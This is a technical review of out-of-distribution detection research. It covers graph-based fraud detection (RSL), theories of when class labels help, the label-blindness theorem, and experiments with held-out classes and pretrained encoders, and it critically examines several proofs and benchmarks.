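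Yang and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance overall on the thirteen graphs of the NeurIPS version. According to an unofficial summary of the paper, RSL improved on the best earlier results on YelpChi, Amazon and Reddit by an average of 3.01 for AUROC, 7.09 for AUPR and 8.95 for FPR95. These gains exactly match the percentage-point differences between RSL and EnergyDef in the preprint, so the results on these three graphs, which have no recorded classes, seem unchanged. On Squirrel, WikiCS and Chameleon, RSL reduced FPR95 by an average of 14.93%. The NeurIPS version also adds a comparison with GRASP, a detector that normally needs class labels. With k-means pseudo-labels, GRASP had an AUROC of 70.31% on Amazon and 51.82% on Reddit, well below RSL's.

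### Which parts of RSL matter

Synthetic nodes raised AUROC on every graph, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. On Amazon, they mainly offset the increase in false positives caused by training a network on the candidates alone. The one-step score had an FPR95 of 19.56%, training without synthetic nodes raised it to 25.18%, and adding them lowered it to 19.60%. AUROC rose from 87.43% to 90.03%, but a site that accepts 95% of its honest customers would catch no more fraud with full RSL than with the score. Full RSL also took 36 seconds on this graph, about as long as EnergyDef, while the score took 6 seconds.

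On Reddit, by contrast, the score's AUROC was only 52.37%, yet a network trained on the nodes it selected reached 61.36% even without synthetic nodes. The network may have done better because it learns from edges, which the score ignores. Another possible explanation follows from the mixture argument. Even a random sample of wild nodes contains some OOD nodes, so a classifier can learn something by comparing that sample with the known nodes. Training on randomly chosen candidates would help to separate these explanations and show how much the one-step score adds.

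Yang and colleagues instead compared their score with four other ways of choosing candidates, keeping the number of candidates and all other settings the same. Three measure how close a wild node is to typical representations of the known ID nodes, and the fourth uses EnergyDef's score. The table gives the final detector's AUROC in per cent. The Mahalanobis version exceeded the time limit on Squirrel.

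| Candidates chosen by | Squirrel | WikiCS | YelpChi | Amazon | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 64.00 | 81.61 | 59.76 | 83.35 | 54.07 |
| Euclidean distance | 64.01 | 78.63 | 52.53 | 53.08 | 62.19 |
| Mahalanobis distance | – | 83.18 | 54.07 | 63.71 | 60.81 |
| EnergyDef | 63.66 | 61.21 | 57.33 | 77.72 | 61.90 |
| One-step score | 64.12 | 84.01 | 66.11 | 90.03 | 64.83 |

The one-step score was best on every graph, but the two distance versions may not have been tested fairly. According to the preprint, smaller values of all three closeness measures indicated that a node was more likely to be OOD. This is correct for cosine similarity but backwards for distances, because a small distance means that a node resembles the known ones. If the experiments followed this description, the distance versions trained the network to reject the wild nodes most similar to honest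 users, which would explain AUROCs close to chance on Amazon and YelpChi. The error could also be only in the preprint's wording.

Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem and is the more informative comparison. It trailed the one-step score by 2.4 points on WikiCS, 6 to 7 on YelpChi and Amazon, and 11 on Reddit. Part of this gap may come from the known OOD examples in the validation set, which the one-step score uses to choose its training step. Cosine similarity has no step to choose. On Squirrel, all the selection methods that finished scored within half a point of one another.

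A detector can get worse by training on candidates it chose itself if it chooses poorly. EnergyDef alone had an AUROC of 70.22% on WikiCS and 86.57% on Amazon. When RSL used EnergyDef's score to choose its candidates, the AUROC fell to 61.21% and 77.72%, presumably because the detector learned to reject the ID nodes it had wrongly picked.

### What the developer has to supply

The wild nodes in the experiments include the test nodes, so some test nodes can become candidates and receive the training label 0. This lets the network adapt to the nodes it will be tested on, although the labels are guesses and don't reveal the right answers.

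The developer also has to choose the number of candidates, and a good choice depends on how many OOD nodes there are. Once the known ID nodes are set aside, about 15% of the remaining accounts on Amazon are fraudulent, while about 5% of the remaining users on Reddit, roughly 360 people, are banned. If a developer took 500 candidates on Reddit, at least 140 would be ordinary users, however good the score was.

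RSL also needs the binary validation set, but it uses the confirmed frauds in that set only to choose a training step. Its network is trained on guessed frauds. The preprint's main comparison leaves out a natural baseline, a network trained directly on the confirmed frauds.

### The error bound

RSL comes with a theorem meant to show that the one-step score misses few OOD nodes, which Yang and colleagues adapt from SAL. In SAL, the filter misses an OOD input if its score is at or below the threshold $T$. With enough known and wild data, the share of wild OOD inputs that the filter misses is at most about

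$$\frac{\max\{0,\; 1 - \Delta/\pi\}}{1 - T/M'}, \qquad \Delta = 0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta R^*.$$

Here $M'$ is an upper limit on the score and $\eta$ is a constant between 0 and 1 from the proof. $R^*$ is the lowest average loss the model can reach on ID data, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The theorem also assumes that the average gradients on wild and ID data differ by more than $\zeta$ for every setting of the weights that fits the ID data well.

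The main term is zero if $\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$. Even with a perfect fit ($R^* = 0$), this condition is harder to satisfy when OOD inputs are rarer. Only a share $\pi$ of the wild data is OOD, so the gap between wild and ID gradients is $\pi$ times the gap between OOD and ID gradients. With a perfect fit, the gap between OOD and ID gradients must therefore be at least $1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 2.6 when $\pi$ is 0.15 and 4.5 when it is 0.05. Du and colleagues report that the conditions hold easily in their experiments with labelled images.

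For RSL, the loss is the squared distance to the target vector, and a low $R^*$ means that the linear layer can map nearly all ID inputs to that target. Centring the columns, a common way to prepare data, undermines the guarantee because the best linear layer then outputs zero, and $R^*$ equals the squared length of the target, its largest possible value.

The proof in the preprint has a more basic problem. SAL's argument relies on OOD inputs having high scores on average. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.2 and OOD inputs average 0.9. If a share $q$ of them scored 0.2 or less, and so were missed, the average could be at most $0.2q + (1 - q)$. The share of missed outliers therefore can't exceed 12.5%.

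In RSL, OOD nodes are supposed to have low scores, and the filter catches those below the threshold. The preprint therefore defines the error as the share of OOD nodes that score at or above $T$. But the key step of its proof limits the share at or below $T$, which is the share that the filter catches, so the proof doesn't establish the stated theorem. With the numbers above, the argument would show that RSL catches at most 12.5% of the OOD nodes.

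The formula's prediction of when detection works best is also implausible. In RSL's version, $M'$ becomes $2/(2t\alpha - 1)^2$, where $t$ is the training step and $\alpha$ the learning rate. Wherever the main term is above zero, it is smallest at $t = 1/(2\alpha)$, regardless of the data. For a learning rate of 0.01, that is step 50. The formula could explain the early peak on Squirrel only if the learning rate were different.

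A correct guarantee would need an upper limit on how far OOD nodes move. If their average score were 0.05 and the threshold 0.2, at most a quarter of them could reach the threshold, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05. Proving this limit would require an assumption about which inputs count as OOD. The point (8, 4) in the earlier example moved farther than both ID points at every step, so the assumption would at least have to exclude long vectors pointing in the same direction as the mean of the known data.

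## How much class labels help

The comparison between RSL and GNNSafe couldn't isolate the effect of class labels. In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training the same kind of network on the same images with and without labels. They also developed a theory of when labels should help most.

### A graph of altered images

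The theory covers contrastive learning, so Du and colleagues treat the ID data as a graph whose points are the $N$ possible altered copies of the images. Let $T(x \mid \bar x)$ be the probability that altering the original image $\bar x$ produces the copy $x$. Without labels, the weight of the edge between two copies is the probability that both come from the same original:

$$A^{(u)}_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x)\big].$$

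Two crops of one Ragdoll photograph have a strong link, while crops that no single photograph could produce have none. Labels add links between copies of different images in the same class. If $q_i(x)$ is the average probability that altering an image of class $i$ produces $x$, the labelled graph has the weights

$$A^{(l)} = \phi_u A^{(u)} + \phi_l \sum_{i=1}^{c} q_i q_i^\top,$$

where $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the balance between the two kinds of link.

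Spectral decomposition turns either graph into representations. It first rescales the weights so that heavily linked points don't dominate, which gives a matrix $\tilde A$. It then looks for $k$ numbers per point such that the inner product of any two points' numbers is as close as possible to the weight between them. The best solution uses the $k$ eigenvectors of $\tilde A$ with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. A network can learn the same representations, up to a rescaling of each point, without ever building the graph. In the unlabelled case with $\phi_u = 1$, it minimizes

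$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)^\top h(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)^\top h(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $x^+$ is another copy of the same image and $x^-$ is a copy of a random one.

OOD points play no part in this training. Du and colleagues place them afterwards, choosing each point's numbers so that its inner products with the ID points match its links to them as closely as possible. If $a$ lists an OOD point's links and $d$ is their sum, its representation is

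$$z_{\text{ood}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\Sigma_k^{-1/2} V_k^\top a,$$

where $V_k$ holds the eigenvectors and $\Sigma_k$ the eigenvalues.

Suppose, for example, that a graph has two Ragdolls and two Sphynxes. Each cat has weight 0.4 with itself, 0.3 with the other cat of its breed and 0.15 with each cat of the other breed. The two largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4. With $k = 2$, both Ragdolls are embedded at (0.5, 0.32) and both Sphynxes at (0.5, −0.32). If labels change the weights to 0.47, 0.43 and 0.05, the second eigenvalue rises to 0.8 and the breeds move apart to (0.5, 0.45) and (0.5, −0.45).

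A Scottish Fold with weight 0.25 to every ID cat lands at (0.5, 0), halfway between the breeds. Adding labels increases its distance from the nearest ID cat from 0.32 to 0.45 if its links stay the same. A dog with weight 0.01 to every cat lands at (0.1, 0), which is well away from both breeds even without labels.

### The error difference and its lower bound

To measure how well representations separate ID from OOD points, Du and colleagues use a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on examples of both. The probe's error is hard to analyse, so they work with an upper limit on it, $\overline R$, which is based on the squared error of a linear fit. The benefit of labels is the difference between the unlabelled and labelled cases:

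$$\mathcal{G} = \overline R\big(Z^{(u)}\big) - \overline R\big(Z^{(l)}\big).$$

A positive $\mathcal G$ means that labels lower this limit. The simplified form of their theorem says that the difference is at least

$$\frac{C\phi_l}{N+M}\Big[1 + \lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F^2\,\big(2N^2 - \lVert\tilde A^{(u)}\rVert_F^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $M$ is the number of OOD points, $C$ is a positive constant and $\tilde A_{\text{OI}}$ holds the unlabelled links between OOD and ID points. The squared norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. According to the formula, labels help most under three conditions:

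- The ID points have sparse links without labels, which makes $\lVert\tilde A^{(u)}\rVert_F$ small.
- The OOD points have strong links to the ID points, as near OOD data does.
- Altering labelled images often produces the other ID points, especially those of the same class, which makes $\lVert q\rVert_F$ large.

Du and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a simulation of three ID classes, each with 40 points. Labels reduced the probe's error from 0.09 to 0 when the OOD points were near the ID data, but made no difference when the OOD points were far away, where the error was already 0 without them. Strengthening the links between OOD and ID points increased the benefit further, to 0.61 when $\lVert\tilde A_{\text{OI}}\rVert_F$ was 120, twice the norm in the near case.

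The first condition has almost no effect on the formula's value, because the squared norm of a rescaled matrix is at most $N$, which is much smaller than $2N^2$. In one test, Du and colleagues weakened the links within classes, and $\lVert\tilde A^{(u)}\rVert_F$ fell from 1.20 to 1.16. With 120 ID points, this changes the term in round brackets only from 28,798.56 to 28,798.65. The weaker links also reduce $\lVert q\rVert_F^2$ by about a quarter, so the formula's value falls unless $C$ rises to compensate. The measured benefit, however, rose from 0.09 to 0.14. This increase is consistent with the formula, which gives only a lower bound, but the formula doesn't explain it.

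A more serious problem is that one step of the proof replaces the smallest eigenvalue of an inverse matrix with the largest eigenvalue of the original matrix. If the original has eigenvalues 2 and 4, the inverse has eigenvalues 1/2 and 1/4, so this step turns 1/4 into 4. With the simulation's settings, the printed formula gives a benefit of more than two billion, although $\overline R$ cannot exceed 2. Du and colleagues report bounds close to the measured benefits, such as 0.07 for a benefit of 0.09, so their calculation presumably includes scaling that the formula leaves out.

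The proof also estimates the benefit of labels from the effect of a very small label weight, and it assumes that the vectors $q_i$ combine only eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. With distinct classes, this requires the unlabelled graph to split into groups with no links between them. The four-cat example violates the assumption, since its second eigenvalue is 0.4. The graph still helps picture what labels do, but the evidence for the three conditions has to come from experiments.

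### The CIFAR-100 experiment

Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with each version of the loss, then trained two kinds of linear probe on the resulting features. They trained the first on 75% of the images in an OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. They trained the second on 300,000 random images and tested it on the OOD datasets, which were not used in its training. In an appendix, they also scored the features by nearest neighbours, which requires no OOD examples. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first without labels and then with them.

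| OOD data | Probe, same OOD source | Probe, other OOD source | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | 85.93 → 89.01 | 55.42 → 67.72 | 58.57 → 74.31 |
| House numbers | 99.96 → 99.97 | 77.09 → 82.97 | 93.85 → 86.31 |
| Textures | 99.80 → 99.86 | 70.94 → 75.15 | 61.68 → 81.11 |
| Places | 99.98 → 99.99 | 79.85 → 85.03 | 70.68 → 85.28 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.95 → 99.91 | 77.57 → 82.71 | 57.91 → 85.89 |
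| LSUN scenes, cropped | 99.20 → 99.35 | 83.43 → 89.49 | 75.50 → 83.23 |

Labels helped both probes most on the near dataset, as the theory predicts. But the first probe could barely improve on far data, because its AUROC on house numbers was already 99.96% without labels. The second probe had more room to improve, and it gained 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and between 4.2 and 6.1 on the far datasets. However, it also started from a much lower AUROC on CIFAR-10. Labels closed 28% of the gap to a perfect score there and between 14% and 37% on the far datasets, so in relative terms near OOD data did not benefit unusually much.

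With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the order was less clear even in absolute terms. The second probe gained 5.8 points on CIFAR-100, which is near OOD, and 6.7 on house numbers, but lost half a point on textures.

Du and colleagues also tested the first condition by measuring the benefit at different stages of training. Between epochs 40 and 240, their estimate of $\lVert\tilde A^{(u)}\rVert_F$ fell from 20,191 to 14,810 and the benefit rose from 0.01 to 0.09. This is weak evidence that sparse links increase the benefit, because longer training changes much else about a network. Also, in the theory, the images and their alterations determine the graph before training starts.

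### What a linear probe can and cannot measure

A linear probe shows how much information about the difference between ID and OOD inputs is easy to read from a representation, not what a detector could achieve without OOD examples. The first probe reached an AUROC of 99.96% on house numbers by training on house numbers. The review site could do the equivalent only with a large collection of confirmed frauds. Without labels, the AUROC on house numbers fell to 77.09% when the probe learned from other images.

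The nearest-neighbour results are more relevant to a site without such a collection, and they fit the near-versus-far prediction poorly. The largest gain, 28 points, was on resized LSUN scenes, which are far OOD. On house numbers, labels lowered the AUROC by 7.5 points and raised FPR95 from 27% to 55%. The formula can't account for this loss because it always gives a positive value.

A probe can also fail to show an improvement. In the four-cat example, the Scottish Fold lies exactly between the two breeds, so no straight line separates it from both, with or without labels. *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (Wang and Li, 2024) instead measures the average squared distance between ID and OOD representations. For the Scottish Fold, adding labels doubles this distance from 0.1 to 0.2, which would help a nearest-neighbour score. The paper's graph also includes wild data, some of which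 shows known classes in a new style. Across five OOD datasets, its method lowered the average FPR95 by 8.34% compared with SCONE, an earlier method for the same task. Both methods use ID labels, so this result doesn't measure how much the labels help.

Even a correct lower bound on the benefit wouldn't show that labels are necessary. If labels are certain to reduce the error by at least 0.07, the error without them may still be only 0.09, which some users could accept. $\mathcal G$ also compares upper limits on the error rather than actual errors. If the error is at most 0.3 without labels and at most 0.2 with them, the actual errors could be 0.05 and 0.1, so labels would have increased the error. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* likewise notes that the analysis doesn't guarantee failure without labels.

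### When labels hide an obvious difference

Later experiments found that labels harmed detection more on far OOD data. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind RSL, studied datasets containing only one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or slides of colon tissue. They held out a third of the classes as adjacent OOD data and used unrelated images, such as handwritten digits and street scenes, as far OOD data.

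The table compares a pretrained DINOv2 encoder with the same encoder after further training on the class labels. Both use nearest neighbours as the score, and results are average FPR95 in per cent over ten datasets. In the last row, the original encoder first rejects images of the wrong kind, and the label-trained one then scores the rest.

| Encoder | Held-out classes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
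| DINOv2 as pretrained | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 after training on labels | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Both in sequence | 65.2 | 3.2 |

Labels helped with unfamiliar classes, as the near-OOD results suggest, but made the detector accept a quarter of the unrelated images. Every slide in the colon dataset shows tissue, so a classifier can tell the classes apart without recording that a picture shows tissue. An image of a digit may then get features similar to those of a slide. Du and colleagues' labelled loss still separates individual images, which may protect some of this information, whereas the encoder in these experiments was trained only to predict classes.

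In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect geometrically. A network can separate $C$ classes using only $C - 1$ directions in feature space, and training on labels tends to shrink the variation in all other directions. If an unrelated image differs mainly in those other directions, a distance score barely detects it. On six of eight datasets, the effective number of directions was close to the number of classes. The two exceptions, datasets of rocks and household waste, have images that vary widely within each class.

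*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) found that networks trained on fine-grained labels consistently detected OOD inputs better than those trained on coarse ones. A network trained to tell Ragdolls from Sphynxes must learn features that might also help it recognize a Scottish Fold as unfamiliar, which a network trained only to tell cats from dogs doesn't need. In Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, the choice of training method and detector mattered more for very unfamiliar images, such as digits, than for near-OOD data.

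A network trained with labels can still keep the other directions. *Beyond the Class Subspace* trains a classifier to also reproduce the part of DINOv2's output that doesn't distinguish the classes. On a dataset of yoga poses, this raised the effective number of directions from 4.5 to 47. Across the eight datasets, it lowered the average FPR95 of nearest neighbours on unrelated images by 12.87 percentage points, while classification accuracy and detection of held-out classes stayed the same or improved slightly.

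## When training without labels must fail

Training without labels can also hide the difference a user cares about. Suppose the known data are pictures of circles and squares, each either red or blue. If the classes are shapes, a green circle is ID and a red triangle is OOD. If the classes are colours, the reverse is true. The known pictures are the same in both cases, so a detector trained without labels gives the new pictures the same scores in both. If it rates a green circle as more likely to be ID than a red triangle 80% of the time, its AUROC is 80% when the classes are shapes and 20% when they are colours. The average of these two AUROCs is 50% for any detector trained without labels.

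A cautious user could reject both pictures, but the detector would have to notice both differences, and its surrogate task may prevent this. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, found that combining random crops with random colour changes was crucial for good performance. If the colour changes can turn a red circle green, the encoder learns to give both circles the same representation. When green is the OOD colour, a green circle is then at distance zero from a known red one, and no distance score can reject it. Training on more shapes doesn't help, because the encoder still learns to ignore colour.

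### The label blindness theorem

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell turn this problem into a theorem. It uses mutual information, which measures how much a representation $z$ reveals about a label $y$:

$$I(z;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid z).$$

The entropy $H(y)$ measures the uncertainty about $y$ in bits, and $H(y \mid z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $z$ is known. Four equally likely colours have an entropy of 2 bits. A representation that only separates red and blue from green and yellow leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so its mutual information with colour is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. A representation that records only shape has no mutual information with colour if shape and colour are independent.

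A representation $z$ of an input $x$ is sufficient for predicting an answer $y$ if $x$ adds no information about $y$ once $z$ is known, so $I(x;y \mid z) = 0$. A sufficient representation is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient representation. If the task is to name the shape in a picture, then the whole picture, the shape and colour together, and the shape alone are all sufficient, but only the shape alone is minimal.

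The theorem assumes that an input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that $x_1$ alone determines the answer $y_1$ to the surrogate task. Yang, Yu and Desell model training as minimizing the information bottleneck loss

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1).$$

The first term penalizes storing information about the input, the second rewards information about the task, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. According to the theorem, any sufficient representation that minimizes this loss has $I(x_2;z) = 0$, so it contains no information about any label that depends only on $x_2$.

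The proof compares representations that depend on $x_1$, on $x_2$ or on both. Suppose there are four equally likely shapes and four equally likely colours, and the task is to name the shape. A representation of colour alone is not sufficient. Shape alone takes 2 bits and shape with colour takes 4, but both provide 2 bits about the task, so storing the colour raises the loss by 2. In general, if the input determines $z$, then $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$. All sufficient representations have the same $I(z;y_1)$, so the best one has the lowest entropy, and including information about $x_2$ would only increase the entropy.

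### Selecting the known classes

A detector's training data contains only some of the classes, and this selection could change what the encoder learns. A lemma by Yang, Yu and Desell shows that selecting data by one of two independent features doesn't change the distribution of the other. For example, if shape and colour are independent and the known objects are all red or blue, each shape is as common among them as among objects of all colours. Naming shapes is therefore the same task as before the selection, and it still doesn't require colour.

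By their corollary, the representation has no information about the labels used to select the ID data, whichever labels the developer chooses. ID and OOD inputs then have the same distribution of representations, so any score computed from the representations has an AUROC of 50%. They call this strict label blindness.

The corollary has a gap, because the loss depends only on the training data. An encoder could output a number for the shape plus the amount of green in the picture. If the training objects are all pure red or blue, the amount of green is always zero, so the representation is minimal on the training data. A green object would still change the output, which a detector could flag. The corollary therefore holds only if the encoder also treats unseen colours like known ones. Training with strong colour changes makes this likely, since some of the altered copies will be green, but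 other surrogate tasks may not.

### When a little information remains

Real features are rarely completely independent of the labels. For this case, which they call approximate label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality. It limits how small the probability $e$ of a wrong prediction can be when a label has $k$ possible values:

$$H_b(e) + e\log_2(k-1) \;\ge\; H(y) - I(z;y),$$

where $H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. If the only labels are "ID" and "OOD", $k$ is 2 and the second term disappears. With equally many ID and OOD inputs, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. A representation with no information about the label then has an error of at least 50%. With 0.1 bits the error is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

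The inequality doesn't show how much information a real encoder keeps, so that has to be measured experimentally. It also sets no upper limit on a detector's error, because a distance score can perform poorly even when the representation contains plenty of information about the label.

### Holding out classes from the same dataset

Most benchmarks take their OOD images from a different dataset, so a detector can succeed with features unrelated to the ID labels, such as the style of the photographs. Yang, Yu and Desell designed the adjacent OOD test to remove this shortcut. They randomly choose 75% of a dataset's classes as ID, treat the other 25% as OOD, and repeat the experiment with three different splits.

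They used three datasets with visually similar classes: about 36,000 photographs of faces showing seven expressions, 16,185 photographs of cars in 196 classes (such as "2012 Tesla Model S"), and 101,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food. On each dataset, they trained one ResNet-50 with labels, another with SimCLR and a third to predict how far an image had been rotated. They used the two label-free networks to score images by nearest neighbours and by SSD's Mahalanobis distance. They also tested diffusion reconstruction, which fills in hidden parts of an image, and CLIPN, which compares images with ordinary and negative phrases for each ID class.

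The table gives average AUROC in per cent for both ways of measuring reconstruction error, and for CLIPN with its extra "unknown" class and with maximum softmax probability.

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, maximum softmax | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, SSD | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
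| Rotation, SSD | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual error | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| Diffusion, squared pixel error | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN, "unknown" class | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |
| CLIPN, maximum softmax | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

On faces and cars, every method trained only on unlabelled ID images was close to chance. SimCLR with SSD had an FPR95 of 95.1% on faces, about what random scores would give. This can happen with the rotation task because the eyes are above the mouth in an upright face whether the person is smiling or frowning, so a network can predict the rotation without recording the expression. Yang, Yu and Desell's heatmaps for a SimCLR network also show that the mouth and eyebrows had little influence on its output.

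The small differences in the faces column mean little, because each split holds out about a quarter of the seven expressions, which is only one or two, and the standard deviations reach 4.6 points. Labels also seem to have helped the label-free encoders, since their best training epoch was selected using a nearest-neighbour classifier. A site without classes could not select an epoch this way.

CLIPN did better than the label-trained network on cars and food but not on faces. Its results depend on how its training captions use the names of the ID classes. Captions that name a BMW 3 Series or a Caesar salad go with pictures much like the test images, but captions with the word "angry" often go with pictures that contain no face, such as a clenched fist. Language therefore helps only when people use the class names to make the same distinction that the detector has to make.

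### The same encoders on easier tests

SimCLR lost less on datasets whose classes look less alike. The next table gives AUROC in per cent for held-out classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, maximum softmax | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 77.6 | 68.8 |
| SimCLR, SSD | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 71.4 | 48.1 |
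| Rotation, SSD | 71.1 | 47.9 |

Matching crops of an airplane photograph is easier if the encoder records wings and sky, which also help to tell airplanes from cats. The rotation task was useful on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, so a surrogate task that suits one set of labels can fail on another.

Tests on far OOD data did not reveal the problem. With faces as ID data, SimCLR with nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 99.7% against CIFAR-10, compared with 52.0% against unfamiliar expressions. With cars as ID data, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 98.1%, and with food it was 99.8%. Image resolution may have made CIFAR-10 even easier to detect, because enlarging its 32 × 32 images to the 64 × 64 pixels used in these experiments makes them blurry. Barkley and colleagues avoid this clue in their small-image tests by first shrinking all images to the lowest resolution in the comparison.

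### Whether the theorem explains the failures

A representation may contain the relevant information even when AUROC is near 50%. Li and colleagues chose feature directions using OOD examples and showed that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance can use the available information poorly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* also reports a gap between unsupervised detectors and an oracle with access to OOD data. A linear probe trained on familiar and held-out expressions could show whether SimCLR discarded the difference between them or the score doesn't capture it.

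Real encoders also keep more information than the minimum. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a projection head, but SSD discards that head and uses the vector before it. This vector can contain details that the head can remove to reduce the loss. The theorem describes a perfectly compressed representation, so it doesn't directly apply to the vector SSD uses.

Methods with a single fixed target are a more extreme case. The answer to their surrogate task is the same for every input, so it has zero entropy, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. If the same reasoning still applied, the minimal representation would be a constant, as in Deep SVDD's hypersphere collapse, and detection would be impossible. But Deep SVDD worked well on handwritten digits, as did the one-step score on the Amazon accounts. These detectors work because training doesn't remove every difference between inputs,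 and because the network's output can change on inputs unlike its training data.

The assumption of independence is also hard to apply to contrastive learning, because whether the surrogate task depends on a feature such as facial expression varies with the photographs in each batch. Contrastive learning uses anything that helps to match two copies of an image. Face shape and background may be enough if every photograph in a batch shows a different person, but expression becomes useful too if the batch includes the same person smiling and frowning.

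A representation that omits the label can still help if it records something correlated with the label. Suppose 10% of the known red and blue objects are triangles, but 90% of green objects are. A detector using an encoder that ignores colour can score triangles as more anomalous because they are rare in the known data. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for detecting green objects is 90%. If shape and colour were independent, it would be 50%. Such correlations may explain part of SimCLR's success on CIFAR, but they can disappear when conditions change.

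Yang, Yu and Desell also draw the broader conclusion that no single label-free detector can work for every set of labels. They rely on the earlier No Free Generalization theorem, by which any representation that loses information about the input also loses the ability to predict some label. This is correct, but that label might be whether a photograph has an even number of grey pixels. The theorem rules out a universal detector without showing that the lost labels include any that people care about. It also applies to representations learned from labels.

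### Labels don't remove the problem

Using labels raised AUROC by 14.4 to 15.5 points over the best method trained only on unlabelled ID images, but the resulting detector was still poor. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, it also accepted 88.2% of unfamiliar expressions, 88.8% of unfamiliar cars and 81.1% of unfamiliar foods.

The networks in this comparison differ in score as well as training, because only the one trained with labels used maximum softmax probability. The difference in score probably matters little. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues tested several scores on networks trained with labels. For a ResNet-50, the average AUROC on held-out classes was 78.3% with maximum softmax probability, 78.4% with the Mahalanobis distance and 76.1% with nearest neighbours.

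The theorem helps explain why labels are not enough, because its surrogate task can be any task, including naming the ID classes. A network that distinguishes anger, fear and happiness may not need the features that would reveal disgust. Yang, Kar and colleagues later used nearly the same proof to explain why networks trained on labels can accept unrelated images. In their example, a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because being purple had never affected the answer. They concede that full compression may not occur in practice and that their experiments don't measure mutual information directly. Both limitations also apply to the earlier experiments on faces, cars and food.

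### Large pretrained encoders

An encoder pretrained on a broad collection of images has learned from much more than the known ID data. Yang, Yu and Desell say their theory doesn't extend to pretraining with labels. Pretraining without labels still uses a surrogate task, but when the images vary widely, that task is less likely to be independent of common distinctions.

Results on the usual benchmarks are encouraging. Barkley and colleagues used the global Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3 features to separate CIFAR-10 (ID) from CIFAR-100 (OOD). AUROC rose from 86.4% to 92.3% to 97.0% as the encoder grew from small to large. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise found that DINOv2 worked well without further training when ImageNet was the ID dataset. Training it on ImageNet's labels made detection worse on three of four OOD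 datasets. But these image tests all take their OOD data from other datasets, so they don't show how well the encoders detect held-out classes.

The held-out-class experiments of Yang, Kar and colleagues test this. With nearest neighbours, the pretrained DINOv2 encoder had an average AUROC of 65.1%, and further training on the ID labels raised it to 75.8%. The next table gives FPR95 in per cent on held-out classes of six datasets, also using nearest neighbours. It compares pretrained DINOv2 with a pretrained ResNet-50 that was further trained on the ID labels, so the architecture differs as well as the training.

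| Dataset | DINOv2, no ID labels | ResNet-50, ID labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 67.4 | 40.0 |
| Satellite photographs | 69.1 | 48.4 |
| Food | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| Household waste | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| Kidney tissue | 89.3 | 92.6 |
| Rocks | 91.9 | 77.3 |

Broad pretraining therefore didn't solve the problem, although labels didn't improve nearest-neighbour detection on kidney tissue either. The DINOv2 model was small, and the DINOv3 results suggest that a larger encoder might do better.

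Pretraining also makes a held-out class harder to define, because the encoder may already have seen pictures of it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* shows how much the choice of OOD data can matter. In one benchmark, the AUROC was 32.6% when the OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC to 91.1%.

### When detection without labels is acceptable

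Yang, Yu and Desell still consider detection without labels reasonable when the surrogate task is closely related to the ID labels, or when a developer expects only near and far OOD data. It is also acceptable when failing to detect a new class does no harm. For example, a system that only has to detect that some disease is present can treat a new disease like a known one.

Training without labels is also acceptable when new classes that closely resemble the known ones are unlikely to appear. This risk is provably never zero when the training data is a finite random sample, but it can be very small. If a class makes up 1% of all inputs, a random sample of 300 misses it with a probability of about 5%, and a sample of 1,000 almost never does. This calculation fails when new classes can appear after the data has been collected. For example, a dataset of diseases gathered today can't include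 future diseases, whereas no new types of World War II aircraft will appear.

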